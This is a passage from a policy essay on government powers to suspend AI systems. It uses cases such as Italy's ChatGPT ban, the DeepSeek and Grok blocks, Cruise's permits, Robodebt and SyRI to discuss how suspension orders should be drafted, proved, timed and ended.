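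Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a window, because software projects take weeks to plan, write and test. This criticism is fair, but because only Italy had a ban, a longer window makes it harder to separate the ban's effect from anything else that affected Italian programmers that April. The two papers also use different comparison countries and measures. Over a month, the ban seems more likely to have reduced output modestly than to have had no effect or caused a collapse, at least among people who publish their code.

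Regulators cannot use any of these figures to estimate how much harm a similar suspension would do now. Programmers rely on AI far more than they did in 2023, and companies have built it into products that might all fail at once. The harm would also depend on whether people could switch to a rival, as they could in Italy.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than they would have expected from trends in other EU countries. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. They also found about 9% more users of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations. The searches don't show how many people went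 on to use a VPN, but the rise in Tor use suggests that some people did more than search.

Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work computers, so workarounds probably helped people more at home than in the office. Suspensions of high-risk systems are likely to be harder for organizations to evade than for individuals, too. A teenager can secretly use a blocked chatbot, but a welfare office that kept scoring 30,000 claimants with a suspended tool would leave records and involve dozens of staff.

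### A company moves and its regulator loses the case

In December 2024, ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that Italy's data protection authority had fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

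The judgment depended on which country's regulator was in charge. When a company has a main office in the EU, the GDPR generally gives its cross-border cases to the authority in that country. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority did not decide on the fine until nine months later.

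The Italian authority argued that the violations had happened before OpenAI had an Irish base. It had sent Ireland its papers on the continuing violations but kept those on violations that had ended. The court rejected this distinction because it would require a regulator to decide what a company had done wrong before establishing whether it had jurisdiction. It ruled that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, but made the parties share the legal costs because the issues were new.

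The judgment annulled the fine, not the 2023 ban, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, national authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months when people's rights need immediate protection. Italy could therefore probably still stop a chatbot in an emergency, but Ireland would have to make the final decision on a company with an Irish base.

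The changes that OpenAI made in April 2023 outlasted the fine. The ban brought them about in four weeks, while three years of investigation and litigation produced no lasting decision on whether the training was lawful. A temporary order can be useful even when the main case fails, but a company may bear the cost of a suspension without a court ever deciding whether it did anything wrong.

### DeepSeek's app, and the copies nobody could recall

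DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a popular chatbot in January 2025. On 28 January the Italian authority asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

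DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before the order, but people who had installed it could keep it. The authority had far less influence over DeepSeek than over OpenAI, which wanted to do business in Europe, and it negotiated no list of changes like the one for ChatGPT. The order used the same legal power as the one against OpenAI but worked much less well because DeepSeek disputed that it had to obey.

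South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January, and DeepSeek then appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The commission advised DeepSeek to suspend new downloads while it fixed the problems, and it did so on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission could only warn users to be careful about what they typed.

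The commission's investigation found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the US without consent. Text that users typed into the chatbot went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped that transfer and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already transferred. Suspending new downloads was enough to get these changes, but it did not cover the people who had already installed the app, whose data was at risk.

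Neither country's action affected the model itself. DeepSeek had published its weights, so anyone could download them and run a copy on their own computer. The privacy regulators had little reason to object to such copies, since they need not send any data to China. But if the fault had been in the model, such as a tendency to rank women's CVs lower, neither DeepSeek nor any regulator could have shut down all the copies centrally. A regulator would have had to find each organisation that used one.

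### Blocking Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments relied on their powers over online content and services.

Malaysia's communications regulator had written to X and to xAI, the company that develops Grok, on 3 January and again five days later. It said their replies relied mainly on users reporting abusive images and did not address the risks in how Grok worked. Reporting an image comes too late for the woman in it, because other people have already seen it.

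Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X told the regulator that it had added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X described its new measures in a letter. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

It is difficult to say how much the blocks contributed. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, before either block began. The following week, it announced broader restrictions on editing pictures of real people. By then, regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating or demanding changes. Indonesia and Malaysia probably added to the pressure, but X might well have made the same changes without the blocks.

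The blocks were also easy to avoid. Users could connect through a VPN or use Grok on X, which neither country blocked. And a national block does little for victims whose abusers live elsewhere. While Malaysia's block was in place, only a change to Grok itself could have stopped someone in another country from making a sexualised image of a Malaysian woman and sending it to her colleagues.

### Cruise's driverless permits

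On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Companies need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on the state's public roads. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, with immediate effect. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test its cars with a human safety driver. Its competitor Waymo had its own permits and continued to carry passengers.

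The DMV said that Cruise had initially shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video for regulators but had internet problems, and had then failed to mention the dragging. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. An automatic duty to hand over complete recordings within a day or two could have halved the delay before the suspension.

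The DMV had already tried a milder measure. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed. This put fewer cars on the road but did not change how they behaved after an accident.

The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for its permits back. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California. No court had to rule on whether the suspension was justified.

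This order had the most complete effect of all the regulators' orders described here. Cruise owned every car, knew where each one was and could not hide a taxi on a public street. It also needed the DMV's permission to operate, so it had a strong reason to cooperate instead of disputing the order for years. The public lost little because people could take another taxi, whereas a hospital that lost its only tumour-detection system would have a much harder time.

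### The Danish intelligence service's language model

An overseer can sometimes get a secret system closed. *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, July 2026) reported that an AI system at PET, Denmark's police intelligence service, was closed after security problems were discovered. The headline credited PET's overseer, TET, with closing it. A Danish post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks* attributes the information to TET's latest inspection report. According to the post, the system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it.

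An intelligence officer who may read one file is often not allowed to read another. A language model trained on both can reveal the second file to anyone who asks the right question. The public could not have noticed this or complained about it, so an inspector with access to the system was probably the only outsider who could have found it.

TET usually makes recommendations to PET rather than issuing orders, so PET may have switched off the system itself. But under Danish law, if PET decides not to follow a recommendation, it must tell TET and send the matter to the minister of justice for a decision. PET will often find it easier to comply than to defend a refusal to the minister.

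### Robodebt and the ombudsman who could only recommend

In 2016 Australia's government automated its search for welfare overpayments in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

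If a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit, the software would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. It would then flag her as having hidden earnings and owing money. If she could not find her old payslips, the department could demand repayment of benefits she had been fully entitled to.

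The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after receiving many complaints around the start of 2017. Its report, published that April, recommended clearer letters, more help for claimants and a proper evaluation before any expansion. The report did not conclude that the scheme was unlawful, and the government cited it to defend the scheme.

The ombudsman could demand documents but could not order the department to stop Robodebt. Even with that power, the ombudsman might have let it run, because the investigation had not established the scheme's main fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging method was not consistent with social security law, and a royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the ombudsman about that advice and about the scheme's legal basis.

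An administrative tribunal did identify that fault. From March 2017, one of its members ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Each ruling helped only the person who brought the case, and because the tribunal did not publish the decisions, other claimants did not know they could make the same argument.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It later refunded the money and agreed to pay compensation, but this could not reverse all the harm. Mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission.

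Australia had several institutions that could have prevented most of this harm. The ombudsman could investigate but had incomplete information. The tribunal understood the fault but could only decide individual cases. The department had both the information and the power to stop Robodebt but did not want to. A law requiring the department to either appeal the first adverse tribunal ruling or suspend new debts could have ended the scheme, or at least brought it before a court, more than two years earlier.

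### How a Dutch court ended SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Authorities used it in low-income neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The court held that without this information, nobody could check whether the system was fair or whether its use of personal data was justified. People did not learn that SyRI had flagged them. Secrecy counted against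 the government, unlike in Australia, where it protected the scheme.

The ruling took effect immediately, and the government did not appeal. Because the court had struck down the legal basis, officials would have needed new legislation to switch the system back on, even if they had fixed one variable.

The case also shows the limits of relying on courts. SyRI remained lawful for almost two years while the case was pending, and the coalition needed money, lawyers and patience that a single claimant would rarely have. The ruling covered only SyRI, and Rotterdam's own fraud score, which had a separate legal basis, ran until 2021. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing law for public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

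### What the quick stops had in common

Regulators and courts based all of these stops on existing rules on personal data, online content, vehicles, welfare and human rights, rather than on laws written for AI. A country can therefore act against some harmful systems before it has an AI statute, as EU countries must do while most duties for high-risk systems are on hold. But the law a regulator uses also limits what it can demand. Italy's data protection authority could demand a better privacy notice from OpenAI, but it would have had a much weaker basis for demanding that ChatGPT write safer code.

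How easily a regulator can stop a system depends largely on who controls the copies. Cruise ran all its taxis itself under a permit, so one decision took them all off the road. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers and could turn it off for a whole country, though some users bypassed the block. No one could control DeepSeek's weights once they were published. Most hiring filters run on the vendor's servers, so they are fairly easy to stop if the vendor cooperates. A welfare agency's own fraud score should be even easier to stop, as long as the regulator has legal power over the agency.

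Regulators also acted quickly when the harm was visible and the people affected could describe it. Anyone could understand a leaked conversation, a sexualised photograph or an injured pedestrian. Robodebt's victims, however, each received a separate letter, and many assumed they had made a mistake. News stories like the one that led to the ChatGPT ban will rarely expose a biased hiring filter, so regulators need regular audits to detect one.

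Short suspensions worked best when the regulator asked for a few changes that it could check itself. For faults that take longer to fix, a regulator could restore access in stages. Italy's authority, for example, could have let existing ChatGPT users return in April and allowed new sign-ups only after OpenAI delivered its information campaign and age-verification plan. OpenAI would still have had a commercial reason to meet those two conditions.

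## Drafting the power to suspend

Most of the regulators that have stopped AI systems so far used powers in laws on data, vehicles or online content. A country drafting a suspension power specifically for AI has to decide who may order a suspension, what triggers it, how much proof is needed, whom it can be imposed on and how long it lasts. It also has to specify how the company can object and what ends the order.

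Vietnam's recent AI law gives officials broad powers in a few sentences, while a recent US bill that has not become law devotes about sixteen pages to a single kind of emergency order.

### Vietnam's stop powers

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 12 lets the authorities seek a system's suspension, recall or re-evaluation after a serious incident. Under Article 10, they can also seek suspension if an inspection reveals discrepancies or a dishonest declaration. Article 35 gives older systems 12 or 18 months to comply, but in the meantime the authorities can suspend or end the operation of any that could cause serious damage. The EU may have given up this power over older systems.

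High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before anyone may use them. The prime minister lists the systems that need a certificate from an outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems can assess their own systems.

Decree 142, which implements the law, has applied since 1 May 2026. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, providers and deployers must report urgent incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days. They must also preserve the relevant logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days. These duties give officials a reasonable amount of early evidence.

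The list of high-risk systems came into force in August. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, counts 46 systems on it, 31 of them in transport. The other categories are ethnicity and religion, education, healthcare, banking and litigation. None covers employment or welfare, so a system that screens job applicants or scores benefit claims for fraud would probably not count as high-risk. Officials could still act against such a system after a serious incident, because Article 12 applies to every AI system.

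Vietnam's AI law sets no time limit on a suspension, sets no standard of proof, and doesn't require a hearing or provide for an appeal. The country's general laws on complaints and administrative lawsuits may fill some of these gaps, but a company could not tell from the AI law how long a suspension might last or how to end it. The verb is also uncertain, since the English translation of Article 12 lets authorities "request" a suspension, while the publisher's summary uses "require". A drafter should write "order" to avoid this ambiguity.

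Article 29 takes a more promising approach by requiring the deployer to compensate the victim if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules. The deployer can recover the money from the provider if they have agreed on this. A hospital facing this liability has a strong reason to switch off a doubtful scanner before any official asks. However, Article 12 requires only developers and providers to suspend a system after an incident, while deployers just have to record it, report it and cooperate. It would be better to require deployers to suspend the system too, since they have to pay for the damage.

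### The US bills

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the AI models that require the most computing power if they present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring filter could never meet this test, but the bill's procedure would suit ordinary systems with some changes.

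Other proposals followed. Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026) describes a bill that senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch presented in September, which would allow a pause of up to six months in the public distribution of a risky model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer texts:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
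- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards.

None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless it is reintroduced.

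The main difference between the MONITOR Act and the July version of FRONTIER is who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act requires approval, which keeps a model off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough, while the July bill lets a model stay on the market until the Secretary finds that it is dangerous. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. A country can use both methods, but even if it requires approval before release, it still needs a power to suspend models because faults can also appear later.

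### Who signs the order

A minister can act overnight and answers to parliament, but may own the system or want to protect the company that makes it. A court is more independent, but it is slower and relies on others for technical evidence. An independent regulator is usually the best choice, as long as ministers can't dismiss its head for an unwelcome order.

The July bill gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, with no Senate confirmation or fixed term. The Under Secretary would be a weak check on the Secretary because they could lose the job so easily.

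The procedure Italy used to ban ChatGPT is a better model. It let one official act at once but required a board to confirm the decision. Italy gives the board a month, but ten days should be enough if it can meet by video. For state-owned systems, the law could let the regulator go to court if a ministry ignores the order.

The July bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors had a recent reason to worry that officials would otherwise improvise. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The Institute for Law & AI complained that, in an emergency government action against a developer, the company got no due process and officials relied on powers never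 designed for such models.

A rule like this prevents officials from avoiding safeguards by choosing another law. It would go too far for high-risk systems in general, because a medical-device regulator must be able to use medical-device law. The legislature could instead require every authority that stops an AI system to follow the same minimum procedure, whatever law it relies on.

### What can trigger a stop

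| Trigger | What the authority must show | A sensible first order |
|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate | The system needs one and doesn't have it | No new sales, and a short deadline for copies that people depend on |
| Refused access | The request was lawful and specific, and the company missed the deadline | Restricted use until the evidence arrives |
| Failed audit | The version in use has a fault under criteria set beforehand | Correction, or suspension if the harm is continuing |
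| Serious incident | Someone came to harm, and the system may have caused it and could do so again | A short suspension during the investigation |

A missing certificate is the easiest trigger to prove, but it can lead to the suspension of a system that works well. Refusal of access works as a trigger only if the law is clear about what the provider must hand over. In Vietnam, a provider's explanations to the authorities need not reveal source code, yet the law also lists source code among the secrets that officials must protect, which suggests that they may sometimes receive it. A provider could reasonably argue that it was entitled to withhold the code.

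A failed audit should not suspend a system automatically. Audits vary in quality, and an automatic rule would in effect give private auditors the power to suspend. But a regulator should not be free to ignore the report either. *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies this problem in the July bill. Licensed auditors of roughly five of the largest developers would have to refer imminent dangers within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on a referral, and reports about smaller developers need not reach the Secretary. The commentary also finds no power in the bill to demand documents.

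The remedy is to attach a deadline to each trigger. After a serious incident or a failed audit, the regulator could have ten working days to suspend the system, choose a milder measure or explain in writing why it will do neither. The auditor or the people affected could then challenge a refusal to act.

### How likely the fault must be

A regulator usually has to decide before it knows whether a system is faulty. It can make two mistakes, leaving a faulty system in use or stopping a sound one. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, H the harm that a stop prevents if it is, and C the loss that a stop causes if it is not. The expected cost of leaving the system on is pH, and the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − p)C. Stopping is therefore better when

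pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(H + C) > C, which means

p > C ÷ (C + H)

H and C must use the same unit and cover the same period. H is a net figure, because a faulty scanner still finds some tumours and patients lose those correct results when it stops.

A hiring filter might have H = 9 and C = 1. Stopping it causes little disruption because recruiters can read CVs themselves for a few weeks. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A hospital tool with no substitute might have H = 2 and C = 3, which gives a threshold of 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%.

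To see which evidence would reach these thresholds, suppose that 50 systems in 1,000 have a serious fault, and that an audit fails 80% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones. Then 40 faulty systems and 95 sound ones fail, so a system that fails has about a 30% chance of being faulty. Suppose also that half the vendors of faulty systems refuse access, compared with a tenth of the others.

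| Evidence | Chance of a fault | Hiring filter (threshold 10%) | Hospital tool (threshold 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Leave on | Leave on |
| The vendor refuses access | 21% | Suspend | Leave on |
| One failed audit | 30% | Suspend | Leave on and test again |
| Two failed audits with unrelated errors | 77% | Suspend | Suspend |

The inputs are invented, and a real regulator will rarely know them, but they show why a single standard of proof works badly. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", requires a probability above 50%. It would leave the filter running after a failed audit and might stop the hospital tool too early.

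Two fixed standards of proof are more practical than one that varies with the stakes, which would turn every case into an argument about what the stakes are. To issue a short provisional order, the regulator would need reasonable grounds for suspicion. To extend the order, it would have to show that a fault was more likely than not. In both cases, it would have to state in writing what people would lose if the system stopped. By the time of the extension, the regulator should have better evidence, or a presumption against a vendor that withholds it.

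The U.S. House of Representatives bill also has two stages. The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" to issue a provisional order, but must make a full written finding to issue a final one. At a hearing on the provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and courts would have to decide how much evidence is adequate.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats rights as quantities to trade. If one filter in five were faulty, the formula would let a regulator suspend every filter on the market without examining any of them. A company is entitled to a decision about its own product, so the law should also require evidence about that product. The formula can also be unfair to job applicants. A woman whom a filter rejects because of her sex has a legal claim, and she should not lose that claim because reading CVs by hand is expensive.

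Some harm is also permanent. An agency can pay a delayed benefit with interest, but a hospital can't go back and find a cancer in time. A regulator should give permanent harm more weight in H, and also in C when a stop could cause it, for example by leaving patients without a diagnosis or bankrupting a small vendor.

The rule assumes that a system is either on or off. Suppose the hospital could keep its tool if a radiologist rechecked every scan, which would prevent 1.5 of the 2 units of harm at a loss of only 0.5 units. This restriction is better than doing nothing above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. Moving from the restriction to a full stop would prevent another 0.5 units of harm but add 2.5 units of loss, so it makes sense only above 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 0.5), or 83%. A good restriction therefore raises the threshold for a full stop from 60% to 83%. The July bill allows such restrictions by letting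 an order cover only certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing.

Finally, the rule does not account for the value of waiting for evidence. Suppose the figures above cover ten weeks, each system has a 50% chance of being faulty, and a two-week test would determine whether it is.

| Choice | Expected cost, hiring filter | Expected cost, hospital tool |
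|---|---|---|
| Leave on for ten weeks, no test | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Stop for ten weeks, no test | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave on during the test, then act on the result | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stop during the test, then act on the result | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Testing greatly reduces the harm in both cases, but the regulator should suspend the filter during the test and leave the hospital tool running. This is the best argument for short provisional orders, but it holds only if someone does the test.

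### Whom the order binds

An order against the provider usually reaches the most copies, but one-off systems and copies the provider can't control need an order against the deployer. The regulator can also order a hosting company to cut a system off. This may work when the provider is abroad and won't answer, but it could disconnect other customers' services, so it should be a last resort.

A vendor could also try to evade an order by changing the product's name or owner. To prevent this, the July bill binds the developer's affiliates and successors, along with anyone who knows of the order and helps them continue. It also covers versions made by retraining, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. A law on high-risk systems could more simply extend an order to every version with the same fault. It should let a vendor apply for the release of a version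 without the fault.

Foreign providers are harder to reach, as Italy found when DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it. Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs an outside certificate, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins report that Decree 142 leaves it unclear how this requirement applies to services sold across the border. Even a clear rule would mainly give the regulator someone to send the order to, and the regulator would still have no control of a server in another country.

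A suspension order is also useless if the provider has no way to carry it out. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a kill switch in AI systems. During the conformity assessment, regulators could ask the provider of a high-risk system to switch off one customer's copy as a test.

The penalty for disobeying a suspension order must exceed the cost of obeying it. Under the July bill, the penalty could reach $10 million for each day a company disobeys, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Those figures are meant for some of the richest companies in the world, so the penalty for a vendor of hiring software needs to be tied to its turnover.

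### Time limits, hearings and the end of the order

The July bill has the most detailed timetable. If the developer and the Secretary used all the time available to them, it would run as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
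| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this step in an emergency by explaining why in writing. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A final order can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current evidence.

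The bill's weak point is that, except for constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could be off the market for 45 days without seeing a judge, and if the order then lapsed, the courts might never review it. This delay is easier to defend when more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured than when a filter ranks CVs unfairly. For high-risk systems, the company should be able to reach a judge within about ten days. The order should stay in force until the judge rules, as the bill provides for final orders, because otherwise companies would appeal just to keep selling.

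A six-month suspension, the maximum in Bennet and Welch's proposal, gives a company time for a serious repair, but a vendor with one product could run out of money first. Vietnam's open-ended suspensions carry the same risk and don't require officials to review the case again. Short suspensions put pressure on the regulator. If its only specialist is ill in the sixth week, the order may expire and let a dangerous system back into use. A vendor could also delay sending its data until the order expires, which the law can prevent by pausing the time limit whenever the company misses a deadline for evidence.

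A provisional order of 30 days, renewable for 90 days at a time, seems reasonable for most high-risk systems. Thirty days is long enough for a two-week test and a hearing. There is no research on the best length.

A suspension order should also include the conditions for ending it. Under the July bill, every order must list the criteria for lifting it and describe a repair if one could remove the risk. The Secretary must lift the order, or the relevant part of it, once the developer meets the criteria or the danger has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The criteria should be specific enough for a vendor to work towards. "Make the filter fair" is too vague, whereas a vendor could work towards "no more than three percentage points between men's and women's rates of wrongful rejection, in a test by an auditor whom the regulator chooses".

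The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with deletions to protect secrets and security, but would not have to publish provisional ones. Congress would receive copies of both within three days. For systems that make decisions about people, the regulator should publish provisional orders too, since a rejected applicant may need to know about the fault to challenge the decision.

### The case against a power to stop

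A government could abuse this power to silence a chatbot that criticises it, or to threaten a company that supports the opposition. The risk is greatest when the grounds are vague. Vietnam's definition of a serious incident includes likely damage to "public order", and its AI law lets officials seek an open-ended suspension without a hearing. Narrow grounds, written reasons and short expiry dates make abuse harder, because a minister who abused the power would have to sign a false statement and repeat it every few months. These safeguards depend on independent courts, so a country without such courts would do better to exclude political speech and news from the power.

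Officials can also abuse the power by not using it, for example to protect a ministry's own fraud-scoring system. A deadline for the regulator's decision and a right to challenge inaction address this better than any limit on suspension orders.

Regulators will also make mistakes. Even a regulator that followed the threshold rule perfectly would often suspend sound systems. If it suspended ten filters, each with a 30% chance of being faulty, about seven would turn out to be sound. Those seven suspensions would still be justified, because suspending a filter does much less harm than leaving a faulty one running. But the seven vendors would have lost sales for the public's benefit, and it is fair to ask who should cover those losses.

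Neither Vietnam's law nor the July bill provides compensation for a mistaken suspension. Compensating vendors for every mistaken order would probably make a small agency too timid. If seven vendors each lost €500,000, the €3.5 million total would exceed the €2.5 million that Spain's AI agency planned to spend on staff in 2024. A sensible compromise is to cover direct losses only when the regulator had no reasonable grounds for the order or kept it in force after the evidence had changed. A vendor that withheld evidence should receive nothing. The money should come from the general budget so that the regulator's decisions don't put its own salaries at risk.

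Companies also argue that strict oversight discourages investment. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that came before the July bill. The concern is plausible, particularly for start-ups, which can't sell other products while they wait. But nobody has measured how much a power to suspend reduces investment, and the use of an export law against Anthropic's models suggests that governments without one may use whatever other power is available. Investors can plan for a 30-day order with known conditions more easily than for the unexpected use of another law.

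Trade law limits how a country designs the power to suspend more than whether it can have one. World Trade Organization rules generally allow a country to restrict unsafe goods if it doesn't discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary. For services, which probably include most software that runs on foreign servers, WTO members must promptly review administrative decisions when an affected supplier asks. A regulator that treats domestic and foreign vendors alike, tries lesser restrictions before suspending a system and allows a fast appeal is therefore in a fairly strong position.

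Rules requiring a local presence are easier to challenge. The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Vietnam, generally prevents governments from requiring a local office as a condition of selling cross-border services, though it allows exceptions. A country with similar commitments could ask foreign providers only for a contact point that accepts legal documents, and rely on orders against local deployers if a provider doesn't respond.

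## Running a suspension from first alert to return to service, in the EU and under national designs

A power to suspend AI systems is only useful if officials can find the right copy of a system, switch it off and keep the service that depends on it running. Hardly any regulator has done this with a high-risk system, so there is no established procedure. EU law supplies some of the steps, and past failures suggest others.

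Suppose a welfare agency has used a vendor's benefits-fraud score since 2028, and a claimants' group sends the regulator 40 complaints from people in one ethnic group. The score wrongly flags 12% of honest people in that group and 6% in another, but nobody knows this yet.

### From the alert to the order

In triage, an official should work out within about three days how many people the system may be harming, whether the harm can be undone, and who can switch the system off. One complaint about a fraud-scoring system proves little, since every such system flags some honest people, but 40 complaints from the same group are a reason to investigate.

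The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes companies' reports of serious incidents as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The system works only if someone compares the reports with each other and with complaints. According to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, Vietnam's law helps by sending all incident reports through one national portal, which will also publish enforcement actions.

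Regulators shouldn't rely on companies to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, another law firm's note, warns that incident reports often trigger regulatory action, which may come within seven days. A company that gets this advice has a reason to decide that an incident wasn't serious.

**Preserving evidence.** On the day it opens a case, the regulator should tell the vendor and the agency to keep the logs, the exact version of the system and its settings. EU deployers normally have to keep logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if a claimant complains after eight months. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office an explicit power to make companies retain data, but the AI Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power. They can demand documents and copy them, so an inspector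 should copy everything straight away.

The vendor will want to fix the score quickly, but the European Commission's *Article 73* restricts changes that could hide the cause of a serious incident. Once the inspector has the sealed copy, the vendor can start work on the repair.

The quick test only has to show whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, so it should take about a week. The inspector reruns 200 logged cases on the copy of the system to confirm that it is the version in use. She then changes one input at a time, such as the claimant's neighbourhood, and counts how many flags change.

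The quick test can't measure how many honest people the score flags. For that, caseworkers have to check a random sample of claims. Twenty caseworkers each checking five claims a day would need two working weeks to check 1,000. Under the threshold rule for suspensions, the regulator should normally suspend a fraud score before this longer test, because the agency can manage without the score for a few weeks.

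**The order and the notices.** The suspension order should name the system version, the offices and uses it covers, and a person in each organisation who must carry it out. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that corrects, disables or recalls a faulty system must inform its deployers. The regulator should also notify deployers directly, because vendors tend to understate their own faults. Its notice should explain when to stop using the system, what to do instead, which records to keep and what to tell the people affected.

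### Switching the system off

| Where the system runs | Who can stop it | How to check | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
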